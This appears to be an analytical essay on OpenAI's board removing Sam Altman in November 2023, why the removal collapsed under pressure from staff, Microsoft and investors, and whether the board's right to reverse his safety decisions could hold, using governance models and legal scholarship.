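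The summary is also OpenAI's own account of its lawyers' work, published together with the news that Altman was rejoining the board and that the directors had full confidence in him. The findings may still be accurate, since the firm interviewed the people who mattered and OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by misreporting what it found. But an outsider cannot tell which of Toner's complaints WilmerHale examined, or how it assessed Murati's screenshots.

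### Whether safety was the reason

According to OpenAI's summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security", the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers or partners. Shear had written on X on 20 November 2023 that he had checked the reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The directors had just appointed Shear and he had not worked under Altman, so he had little reason to protect Altman.

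This evidence rules out the popular story that the directors found a dangerous product and fired the man who wanted to sell it, but it is compatible with Toner's complaint about safety processes. A director might think that every OpenAI product was safe enough and still conclude that she could not rely on the chief executive to tell her when one wasn't. Her complaint would be about honesty, but it would matter mainly because of safety. OpenAI's finding covers disputes about safety more clearly than it covers this kind of distrust.

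Some reports linked the removal to a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". On 22 November 2023, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that researchers had written to the board before the removal about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Q* could reportedly solve some school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received one.

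Altman later referred to an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that a project of that name existed, but not that the directors fired him over it. Sutskever probably knew as much about the research as anyone on the board, and when he explained his case against Altman in the deposition, he described lies and quarrels among executives. The story remains unconfirmed, and both Shear's statement and the WilmerHale finding count against it.

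### Whether the removal was justified

The directors were legally entitled to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale agreed. Whether they were right to do so is harder to say. They had Sutskever's memo, they had learned of things late themselves, and, if Toner is correct, they had evidence that Altman had lied to them about one another. That is enough for a board to stop trusting its chief executive. Murati's later testimony makes their view of him look more reasonable than it did in 2023.

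The evidence was weak support for dismissing Altman immediately. Several allegations had passed through two or three people, and the directors could have checked the most serious one by asking Kwon a single question. They could also have asked Altman about his alleged lies.

The directors' best defence is that an inquiry would have given Altman time to save himself. They had exactly the four votes they needed, Altman was already trying to change the board, and Sutskever feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear. This is a good reason for secrecy before the vote, but it doesn't justify doing so little checking in secret, since McGrew and Ryder could presumably have kept a confidence, as Murati had.

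On the evidence now public, the directors had reasonable grounds to distrust Altman but had not done the work needed to justify removing him when they did. Someone who gives more weight to a director's duty to act on distrust could reasonably conclude that the removal was justified. A written finding on the DSB incident, or on what Altman told directors about Toner, could strengthen or weaken the directors' case.

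### Whether the board was getting the information it needed

The evidence about what the directors had been told is clearer, and it does not depend on Altman's motives. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from Twitter, and Zilis testified that the board objected to the lack of communication about its release. Toner has also said, though not under oath, that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. To find out what Altman's deputies thought of him, the outside directors needed a colleague to send them another executive's screenshots by disappearing email.

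Taylor testified to the contrary about his own time as chairman. The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk, nobody has more to lose* quotes him as saying that Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members". Taylor joined after the crisis and was describing a later board, so he and Toner could both be telling the truth. Altman may have become more careful after a board fired him for a lack of candour, or he may have got on better with the new directors.

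OpenAI published nothing from WilmerHale on whether the old directors had received accurate information about safety. It announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors along with the findings, which is sensible given that the old board had to learn things through private screenshots. But a hotline only helps if people use it, and someone who believes the lawyers have approved a shortcut would see no reason to report it.

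The GPT-4 Turbo episode best illustrates how little the directors could see. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and had sat on the board since its early years. He raised the episode in a memo calling for Altman's dismissal, yet even two years later he could not say whether the model had gone through its safety review.

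## Why the removal did not hold

The directors dismissed Altman on a case they had barely checked and were unwilling to publish, and within five days they had agreed to take him back. One explanation is that employees, Microsoft and other investors had so much leverage that no dismissal of Altman could have lasted. Another is that the directors could have made the dismissal last but mishandled it. Each explains part of what happened. The people who wanted Altman back could have seriously harmed OpenAI however well the directors behaved, but the directors' secrecy and silence helped unite people who wanted different things.

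### The share sale

Many OpenAI employees held shares that they could not sell on a stock exchange because the company was private. In November 2023 they were about to get a rare chance to sell. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An employee who owned 0.01% of the company had about $8.6 million on paper.

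The Information reported that Altman's removal put the planned sale of employees' shares at risk. If many researchers left, the shares would be worth far less, and the buyers might lower their price or withdraw. Every employee with shares therefore stood to lose money if colleagues resigned, and the quickest way to protect the sale was to bring Altman back. The sale went ahead after his return, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI gave employees an extra month to decide whether to take part.

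The tender offer gave employees reasons both to demand Altman's return and to stay at OpenAI. Anyone who resigned in protest would probably have missed the sale or sold their shares for much less. If the tender offer had been the only thing at stake, the directors could reasonably have doubted a threat to quit, since people don't usually give up millions of dollars they expect to receive within weeks.

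### Microsoft and the other investors

OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft could have cut off its access. Nothing in the reported testimony of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggests that he threatened to do so. He had little need to, since the directors knew that OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers.

Microsoft also had less to lose from OpenAI's collapse than OpenAI did. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Nadella about his podcast remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Nadella replied that he meant the technology. He said that if OpenAI imploded, Microsoft would still have its position in the AI being developed: "We have agency" (Courthouse News). Nadella had a reason to play the remark down, because Musk's side was trying to show that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. But even on his milder reading, Microsoft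 could wait out the crisis in a way the directors could not.

Microsoft had been seeking a position like this for some time. In a 2022 email about the rising cost of the partnership, Nadella wrote that it made no sense to spend so much "and not have control of destiny", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He wanted a new agreement that would also give Microsoft OpenAI's know-how.

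Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. The Information named Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, and Bloomberg News named Thrive, which was leading the share sale. They had no votes, but OpenAI would need money from investors like them for years. They reportedly drew up a list of possible new directors that included Bret Taylor, who became chairman. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates for the board. WIRED reported that the Microsoft group vetoed at least two of them and that one candidate later joined. Nadella called these suggestions, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for its computing power.

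### How Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign credible

A threat to resign works only if the people making it would plausibly carry it out. Microsoft's offer to hire every OpenAI employee made their threat more credible, because they could expect to have a job if they left.

| Situation | Before Microsoft's offer | After Microsoft's offer |
|---|---|---|
| The employee leaves and most colleagues stay | Loses salary and probably the share sale, and has to find work | Has a job with Altman, but probably loses the share sale |
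| The employee stays and most colleagues leave | Works at a gutted company and holds shares worth much less | The same |
| The employee leaves and most colleagues leave | Has to find work at the same time as hundreds of others | Does similar work with Altman, the same colleagues and Microsoft's computers |

Before Microsoft's job offer, resigning was risky. Afterwards, an employee who expected most colleagues to leave had little reason to stay, because the shares would lose most of their value anyway and a comparable job was available elsewhere. As more people signed the staff letter, employees had more reason to expect a mass departure, and so more reason to sign. On 21 November Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised OpenAI's staff roles that matched their pay. It is unclear whether Microsoft would also have compensated them for the lost share sale.

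Nadella testified that he worried employees would leave en masse and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to work for Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News. The offer protected Microsoft either way, since it would keep OpenAI as a partner if Altman went back and would get him and probably much of the staff if he did not.

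The threat had weaknesses. The signatories wrote that they might leave, and moving hundreds of people to a new employer would have been slow and expensive. Some might have gone elsewhere. On the Monday, Mira Murati asked Nadella for a public statement supporting the whole team because she did not want to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. The chance that staff would scatter would have been little comfort to the directors, because OpenAI would have lost those researchers wherever they went.

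A threat to destroy a company also works only if its directors mind losing it. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi", and Toner reportedly said that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But the three holdouts settled about two days later, so they presumably did care, or came to think that a charity controlling a company with no staff could not do much for humanity.

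### What the directors mishandled

The four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati as interim chief executive on Thursday 16 November, the day before they told him, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. This fits the written procedure that OpenAI's 2016 bylaws allowed. The directors handled the legal steps well enough that nobody seriously disputed that Altman had been removed, but they had done very little to make sure that anyone would work with them on Friday afternoon.

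The directors did almost nothing to prepare Microsoft, which heard the news about a minute before the public. The Wealth Advisor reported that Nadella learned of it when somebody pulled him out of a meeting. The directors needed him to tell OpenAI's staff and customers that the company would carry on as before, but he began the weekend with no reason to defend their decision and several reasons to help reverse it. If they had called him even an hour earlier with two or three examples of what Altman had done, he could have chosen whether to support them.

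Employees received a single sentence of explanation, about Altman's candour. In a memo that Axios obtained, OpenAI told them that the removal was not due to "malfeasance", which made the accusation sound even less serious. On Sunday, in a statement quoted by Field, the directors said that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. But they still gave no examples, and they announced a third chief executive at about the same time.

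The directors had also not settled who would run the company. According to Toner's testimony, Murati told them that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. In texts that became trial exhibits, Altman asked Murati whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. The person the directors had put in charge was therefore using the job to bring Altman back. They then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a stranger to the staff whom she described to Altman as "rando twitch guy".

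Sutskever has criticized the board's handling of the removal more than any other director who took part. Besides the board's haste and inexperience, he blamed "legal advice that wasn't very good" when he testified at the trial (WIRED). In his deposition he denied a report that he had expected the employees to cheer, but said he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way". This was a surprising misjudgement for someone who worked with them every day. It also explains much of the board's lack of preparation, because directors who expected indifference would have had little reason to prepare an explanation, line up a successor or call the largest investor.

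### The directors' defence

Toner said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the directors had told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. She said they were sure that if Altman suspected their plans, he would do everything he could to undermine the board before it could act. Sutskever gave a similar reason for not sending Altman his memo.

Altman's actions after his dismissal support the directors to some extent. According to the New Yorker's 2026 investigation, he gathered advisers and lawyers at his house to plan his return, including the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, who sent a journalist negative information about the board. In Altman's defence, someone who thinks he has lost his job unfairly is entitled to fight for it. Still, he could probably have organised a similar campaign a week earlier, when losing a single director's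 vote would have prevented his removal.

Tasha McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the for-profit company, at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher" (Piedmont Exedra). This explains why the directors thought they should not wait. A board that thinks it is losing control of a company that may build dangerous technology has good reason to act soon, but that doesn't explain why the directors could not take another week to prepare.

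The directors' silence after the announcement is harder to defend, since Altman already knew and they no longer needed to surprise him. They may have had two other reasons for it, although these are inferences. Most of their evidence had come from Murati, so they could hardly publish it without exposing her. They may also have been following their lawyers' advice, since detailed accusations of lying can lead to a lawsuit. Altman himself wondered in a text to Murati whether the board was preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him.

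Toner gave her own account soon afterwards in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. She said the directors had aimed "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023). She accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to take Altman back, and said a lawyer for OpenAI had claimed that the directors would be breaching their duties if the company fell apart. If so, the people pressing the directors to resign were also telling them that refusing was legally risky. But she still gave few details of what Altman had done, so supporters had little more information with which to defend the decision in December than in November.

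### Sutskever's change of side

Sutskever backed Altman's return because he had come to fear for the company, not because he had changed his mind about Altman. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said, as reported by Hemmadi (2026) in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*. He testified in 2026 that he had supported the dismissal because an environment where executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal".

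Sutskever's testimony is good evidence that leverage mattered. He still believed the accusations, had written the memo setting them out, and gave way because he thought OpenAI would not survive. Hemmadi places his reversal after Microsoft offered to hire all the staff and the staff threatened to quit. This is the natural order of events, although Sutskever also said he was largely unaware of Microsoft's plans that weekend. He could have feared for the company without knowing about the offer, since employees were already resigning.

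Sutskever owned a valuable stake in OpenAI, so he had a financial reason to save it. When Molo asked him at his deposition whether he had been worried that Saturday about losing his shares, Sutskever said no. He is not a neutral judge of his own motives, but he had voted for a removal that put those shares at risk. Two days before he changed sides, he had also heard the executives warn that OpenAI would be destroyed, and he could have given way then if money had been his main concern.

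The holdouts still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides, but they had lost the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI, and with him the board's scientific authority. He had defended the removal at a staff meeting on Friday. By Monday he had signed a letter that called the board incompetent, and the three remaining directors had to defend accusations that he had written but would no longer defend in public. Early that morning Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". When Scott asked whether it was real this time, she said it seemed so and that Sutskever had "signed our petition" (Field).

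### Murati's role in the return

Murati mattered more than Sutskever because she could have changed what the staff believed in the first few hours. She was the acting chief executive, ran much of the company's work, and had supplied most of the evidence. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had added significantly to the board's concerns.

Toner sharply criticised Murati's conduct after Altman's removal, calling her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". She said that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that she had been a significant factor in the removal. In Toner's view, Murati waited to see how events would unfold and did not understand, "either willfully or not", that she had a pivotal part to play in legitimising the board's decision (Field).

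Murati describes the same days quite differently. She testified that she supported Altman's return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. At a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco on 4 June 2026, she said that once she saw what the directors' decision could do to OpenAI, she felt she had to act quickly, and that the company would probably have fallen apart otherwise. She also said that she had known at every point what she needed to do, however chaotic it looked from outside. The conference remarks come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Bloomberg.

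The messages from the time fit Murati's account better on one point. Whatever she was doing on Friday, by Sunday she was not waiting to see which side would win. Between early Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 texts about whether he could return. She told him that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this", refused to put her name to the board's Sunday statement, and was the first to sign the staff letter.

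Toner has a stronger case on openness. Mira Murati's was the first signature on the letter complaining that the board had given no evidence, although she had given the board much of its evidence herself. She also told Altman in their texts that the directors had walked her through all the reasons he could not be chief executive. She therefore knew far more about the case than almost anyone else who signed, and most of the signatories did not know about her part in it.

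A fairly innocent explanation for her behaviour is that she had never asked for Altman's removal. In September 2022 she had written him a list of complaints about constant panic and changing priorities, and had apparently shared it with him directly. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had been asking him to lead with clarity. She could have complained bitterly about Altman and still been horrified when the board fired him. The directors seem to have assumed that because she gave them evidence against him, she would support his removal. They could have avoided this mistake by asking her before they signed.

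Mira Murati's claim to have saved the company is hard to test, because she was partly responsible for the danger. If she had told the staff on Friday that she had raised serious concerns and would stay to run OpenAI, fewer of them might have prepared to leave. She probably had other realistic choices that day, but by Sunday the only ones left may have been Altman's return or the company's collapse.

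### Why nearly everyone signed

The staff letter, signed by 97 percent of the company, was certainly partly a vote of confidence in Altman. Employees also showed their support for him by posting hearts on X with the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The best evidence of loyalty is that Brockman, Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. The dozens who reportedly resigned on Sunday night over Shear's appointment may also have been loyal to Altman, or may just have been tired of the board.

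Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed for a different reason. She told the jury she was afraid that employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. She saw Altman's return as "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate", according to a report reposted by Sarkariforms. Microsoft's offer therefore gave employees who wanted to follow Altman somewhere to go, and also gave those who dreaded working for Microsoft a reason to demand him back.

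Toner said on the podcast that many employees were afraid Altman would retaliate if they did not support him. She also thought that they had been given a false choice between his immediate return and the destruction of the company, and that some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer. This is an informed guess, since Toner was on the losing side and could not know what hundreds of people were thinking. Fear of retaliation becomes more plausible as the number of signatures grows, because a missing name is easy to notice once more than 700 of about 770 employees have signed and Altman is likely to return.

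Altman also knew about a staff letter before the board received it. In the texts, he asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the directors, and she answered that it "wouldn't matter". The letter was therefore part of a negotiation as well as an expression of staff opinion, though that doesn't make the signatures insincere.

The share sale probably influenced many of the signatories, but nobody has published figures showing how much. If money had been the main motive, employees with large holdings should have signed earlier and at a higher rate than new recruits with few shares. Because nearly everyone signed, any difference would appear mostly in the timing. Most people probably had several reasons for signing, and we can't determine from the signatures alone how much each one mattered.

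### Whether the removal could have held

Suppose that on Friday 17 November the directors had published three or four specific examples of Altman misleading them, and that Murati had told staff she had raised concerns herself and would stay on as chief executive.

Some of the damage would have happened anyway. Brockman would surely have resigned, and the three researchers who left on Friday would probably have followed him. Altman would have denied the accusations, and many employees would have believed him. At the trial he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Nadella would have wanted to keep Altman away from Google, so Microsoft might well have hired him. The investors in the tender offer might have asked for a lower price.

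If the board had explained the removal and appointed a chief executive whom the staff already knew, far fewer than 97 percent of them might have signed the letter. Campbell and Sutskever both signed because they thought the company was about to disintegrate, which would have looked much less likely under a familiar chief executive. The explanation would also have answered Nadella's complaint that he had not been given one. Monday's threat to leave for Microsoft was credible because employees expected their colleagues to go, so the board would have benefited if they had expected more colleagues to stay and had found staying safer.

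The best objection to publishing the directors' reasons is that those reasons did not persuade Murati, who had supplied most of their evidence. The directors explained their reasons to her, and she still wanted Altman back, so a web page probably would not have persuaded the rest of the staff. Publication would also have shown how much of the case was second-hand, and Altman's supporters would have quickly found the weak parts.

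Murati heard some of the directors' reasons after they had committed to removing Altman, when the company was already in turmoil. Her demand that they legitimise the decision suggests she wanted something they might have been able to provide, perhaps an outside investigation. The directors could have commissioned one and put Altman on leave while it ran. He would still have fought back, but he would have found it harder to rally the company against an inquiry than against an unexplained dismissal.

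The removal would probably have lasted beyond that week if the directors had given reasons and had Murati's open support, though OpenAI would have lost some senior researchers and possibly the share sale. Reasons without her support would probably not have been enough. Microsoft could have made almost any removal fail by hiring OpenAI's staff aggressively and withholding computing power, but it is uncertain how far Nadella would have gone against a well-explained decision.

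Several kinds of evidence could settle more of this:

- Murati's messages with the directors between Thursday and Sunday would show what she meant by legitimising the decision. If she asked for an inquiry or a fuller statement and they refused, mishandling becomes the better explanation. If nothing would have satisfied her, leverage does.
- Microsoft's internal messages from Friday afternoon would show whether Nadella had decided to back Altman before he asked the board for its reasons. If he had, a better explanation would have made little difference to him.
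- The terms of the tender offer would show whether the buyers could withdraw or cut the price if the chief executive left. If they could, the employees stood to lose money however well the board explained itself.
- The time of each signature, matched to the signatory's shares and to the news of Shear's appointment and Microsoft's offer, would help to separate loyalty from money and from fear of a collapse. A surge after Shear's appointment but before Microsoft's offer would count against the directors' choice of successor. A surge only after the offer would suggest that Microsoft made the difference.

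## Whether a board that could not remove its chief executive can still reverse his decisions

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 but could not keep him out. A month later, OpenAI put in writing the board's lesser power to reverse his safety decisions. A reversal needs much less cooperation from staff and investors than a dismissal does, so the board may be able to reverse a decision even though it could not remove him. But a reversal is harder in other ways, because the directors have to hear about a particular decision in time and then depend on the person they have just overruled to carry out their order.

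The failed removal is therefore fairly weak evidence that the board could not carry out a reversal its directors can explain and document, though it is stronger evidence that the board could not carry out one that staff and investors would think groundless. A lack of information looks like the more serious obstacle, because it can prevent a reversal even if no one resists.

### When the board knows less than the chief executive

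*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its model is meant to cover hierarchies such as a board of directors and its management. The superior can always overrule her subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does, she will usually accept what he proposes.

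The two of them have to choose one project from several that look identical until somebody investigates. Some of the projects are so bad that neither person would choose blindly. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. There are three possible results:

- If the superior is informed, she chooses the project she likes best, whatever he recommends.
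- If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite. She accepts it, because doing nothing would be no better for her and a blind choice could be much worse.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose that a board is informed about 20 percent of decisions and its chief executive about 90 percent, so E = 0.2 and e = 0.9. The chief executive decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of cases, the board decides in 20 percent, and nothing happens in the remaining 8 percent. The board has the formal right to decide in all of them. (These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has published a measurement of either probability at OpenAI.)

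How much an ill-informed board loses this way depends on how closely the chief executive shares its aims. If the board's favourite project is worth 100 to it and the chief executive's favourite is worth 80 to it on average, the board can expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 80 = 77.6, before counting its own effort. If his favourite is worth only 20 to the board, the figure falls to 34.4.

OpenAI's arrangement differs from this basic model because its chief executive doesn't need the board's consent. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant that fits better, in which the subordinate goes ahead without permission and the superior can stop him later, at some loss to herself. She overrules him only when she would gain more than she loses. If the board would lose 5 by cancelling a launch, for example, it will accept a decision it could improve by 3 and cancel one it could improve by 12. So directors who never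 reverse small decisions may just be sensible. Because the board loses more by stopping a model after its release, the same directors would also tolerate worse mistakes then than before it.

Even an ill-informed board has some power. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an ill-informed superior accepts her subordinate's proposal because even his favourite project is no worse for her than doing nothing. They note in a footnote that if one of the projects would harm her, she can refuse everything until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. Directors who fear a catastrophe are in much the same position. They can forbid the release of an AI model until they have seen its test results, even if they don't understand the model. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive's decision stands unless the board acts, so he does not first have to show the directors that his decision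 is not harmful. They could probably require this with a standing order, using their general control of the company.

The directors may not be able to rely on the chief executive to keep them informed. In the model, a subordinate gains by helping his superior investigate only if her favourite project would give him, on average, more than a fraction e of what his own favourite would, or more than 90 percent if e = 0.9. An executive who knows the business well and wants something different from his directors therefore does better by telling them little, even if he never lies to them. So the reports that OpenAI once promised to send the board without a request are more valuable than they may look. Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, so a right to reverse the launch would have been no use to her beforehand.

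AI may widen the gap between what a chief executive knows and what the board knows. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who shares information with directors because he wants their advice. If he can get advice privately from an AI system, he has less reason to tell them things. In the model, companies respond by making their boards less independent, which restores some of the flow of information but also makes chief executives harder to dismiss. Directors who use AI themselves recover only part of the lost oversight. The result is theoretical, and it should matter less where rules force the chief executive to disclose information. It could still apply to OpenAI, whose chief executive presumably has as good access to AI advice as anyone.

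Comparisons of companies' safety policies mostly measure formal authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 90 percent for board-level oversight of risk, tied with Naver, a South Korean internet company, for the highest score among twelve companies. Nine of the twelve score 10 percent or less. OpenAI deserves credit for its written policy, but the equal scores are a little generous to it, because Naver's board makes the final decision itself while OpenAI's can only reverse one. A score based on the text also cannot show how much the directors know when a decision comes up.

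### If the chief executive refuses

Suppose the directors do find out in time. Whether their order would hold depends on what everyone expects to happen if the chief executive refuses, which a simple game with three steps can describe:

1. The board reverses the decision.
2. The chief executive complies or resists.
3. If he resists, the board tries to remove him or yields.

The board's choice at the last step determines the earlier ones, so this example starts there, with invented payoffs. A successful removal is worth 10 to the board, a failed one is worth −20, and yielding is worth 0. If p is the chance that a removal succeeds, trying one is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, which is above zero only when p is greater than two thirds. With a fifty-fifty chance, the board would expect to lose 5 by trying, so it would yield.

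A chief executive can safely resist a reversal if he thinks p, the chance that removing him would succeed, is below two thirds and he understands how the directors see it. A board that foresees this may never issue the reversal. Above two thirds, the directors would try to remove him for resisting, so a chief executive who values his job more than the launch complies. The removal power can thus support the reversal right without being used. The failed removal of November 2023 matters because it presumably lowered people's estimates of p.

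A board that has never reversed a decision could therefore be either very weak or very strong. Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that counting how often a superior overrules people is a misleading measure of real authority unless one allows for the proposals that subordinates never made because they expected her to refuse.

The two-thirds threshold depends on the invented payoffs, and changing them is instructive:

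| Cost of a failed removal | Cost of yielding | Chance of success above which the board acts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 67 percent |
| 40 | 0 | 80 percent |
| 20 | 10 | 33 percent |
| 20 | 20 | Any chance at all |

Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, so their successors may want better odds of success before they attempt a removal. They would lose little by yielding to the chief executive on a fairly harmless decision, but directors who believe that a launch could kill thousands of people should be willing to act on much worse odds. A chief executive who understands this will find it riskier to resist them over a dangerous model than over a trivial one. The reversal right should therefore be most credible in the cases for which OpenAI wrote it, provided that the chief executive believes the directors are that worried.

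Dismissing Altman for defying a reversal might be more likely to succeed than the dismissal in 2023. The directors then cited a general lack of candour and gave no examples. If he defied a reversal, they would have a written order and a dated refusal, which they could easily explain to Microsoft and the staff. Many people who would not support a dismissal over candour might support one over open disobedience on safety. It is impossible to say how many, and the number would depend on whether they thought the order made sense.

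A shrewd chief executive would probably not refuse outright. He could ask the board to reconsider, follow the order slowly, or release a slightly different model that the order did not mention. The directors would then have no clear act of defiance to cite. They could also make the dispute public or give the order directly to the executive who runs the launch, though the game leaves out these choices. A long, quiet dispute seems more likely than an open confrontation, and it would favour the chief executive, who is at the office every day.

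### Why the lesson might carry over

The staff and investors who defeated the removal could also oppose a reversal. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains why they might. It takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that companies with dispersed shareholders tend to lose their social commitments. A bidder can offer to buy such a company and run it more profitably but less responsibly. Small shareholders sell because each feels that his own decision hardly matters, and boards that fear such a bid become less responsible before one is made.

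OpenAI had no scattered shareholders of this kind, and the chapter argues that it guarded against the wrong people. The danger came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company can't function without. An ordinary shareholder can only complain or sell, but OpenAI's researchers could stop work and Microsoft could turn off its servers. Altman once told an interviewer that losing those servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI.

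On this account a chief executive who resisted a reversal would have powerful friends, because the people who could cripple the company would also lose money from a delay. Employees' stakes were growing fast, too. The chapter reports that a share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. (It calls this an increase of nearly 300 percent, but it is about 176 percent.)

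The chapter is weakest on motive. It attributes the staff revolt largely to equity, though employees also had reasons such as loyalty and fear that OpenAI would collapse. It acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about whether the board misjudged its opponents. It also doesn't consider whether the same people would fight as hard if the board postponed a single product, which is what matters for the board's right to reverse safety decisions.

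The chapter does suggest ways to weaken employees' motive to resist a reversal. A company could give them more shares if it meets safety goals, so that they would lose less from a reversal and might even gain. It could also raise money through cheap debt that turns into equity if the company abandons its mission. The chapter acknowledges that somebody has to measure safety, that dangers may appear long after a three-year bonus has paid out, and that few investors want to lend on such terms.

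Within weeks of the crisis, Tallarita (2023) applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he concluded that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He thought good governance could help for a while, but only governments could manage catastrophic risks in the long term. His warning applies to reversals after a model has escaped control, and less to reversals before release, when the model can still be stopped. A board can also be useful in the meantime, even though it cannot replace a government.

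*AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, describes a precedent that involves a single decision instead of a dismissal. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, over the objections of its owner, Unilever, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence, because they thought selling there was inconsistent with the brand's social mission. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever undid their decision by giving the licensee everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently.

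Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and also set back their own cause, and they think OpenAI's directors did the same in 2023. Scholars usually worry that such directors will do too little, and it is useful to have the contrary danger spelled out. But two companies are a small sample, as they accept. Unilever also kept control of Ben & Jerry's operations and finances, whereas no owner stands above OpenAI's nonprofit board. And for about two decades before 2021, Unilever and the directors had settled their conflicts behind closed doors, so the arrangement may have restrained Unilever fairly well for most of its life. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, and the paper thanks Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, for his comments.)

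Other scholars make broader claims. Fried and Reiter quote a forthcoming article by Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who call the influence of public-interest directors at companies such as OpenAI "largely symbolic" because these directors usually have no shareholders or money behind them. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), mainly a study of OpenAI's public language, concludes from Altman's reinstatement that governance is unsound if it is open to pressure or capture. That standard is too high, since every board is open to some pressure, and the important question is how much a particular decision would provoke.

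### Why a reversal might hold

Reversing one of Altman's decisions would probably provoke much less opposition from employees than removing him did. In 2023 they could follow him to Microsoft, but if the board only postpones a launch, he still works at OpenAI. Staff who disagree can argue for releasing the model next month. Some employees, including those who tested the model, may agree with the directors, whereas in 2023 almost nobody at the company would defend the board in public.

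Less money is also at stake when a board reverses a decision than when it removes the chief executive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites a Bloomberg report that outside investors were pulling out of purchases of employees' shares after the removal and considering valuing their stakes at zero. It is hard to imagine them doing this over one delayed product. Suppose, with invented odds, that losing Altman carried a 20 percent chance of halving the value of an $86 billion company. The expected loss is $8.6 billion, or $860,000 for an employee with 0.01 percent of the shares. If a three-month delay costs the company $1 billion, the same employee loses $100,000. Employees would complain a lot about a loss of that size, but they probably wouldn't resign en masse.

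The comparison is less favourable when the delayed model is the company's main product and competitors are close behind. Fried and Reiter argue that companies without such directors will rush to take the opportunities that others give up. If so, a reversal could permanently lose OpenAI customers while doing little for public safety, and staff could reasonably object on both grounds. A chief executive might also well resign if the board overruled him three times in a year, and the directors would then face a crisis like that of 2023.

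Investors seem to take the board's power seriously. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* notes that they reportedly balked at control by the nonprofit board after Altman's brief dismissal. They would have had little reason to object if they thought the board had no real power. They may fear the turmoil caused by a failed attempt to remove him as much as they fear that the next attempt will succeed. In either case, the directors can hurt investors, which gives the board some bargaining power.

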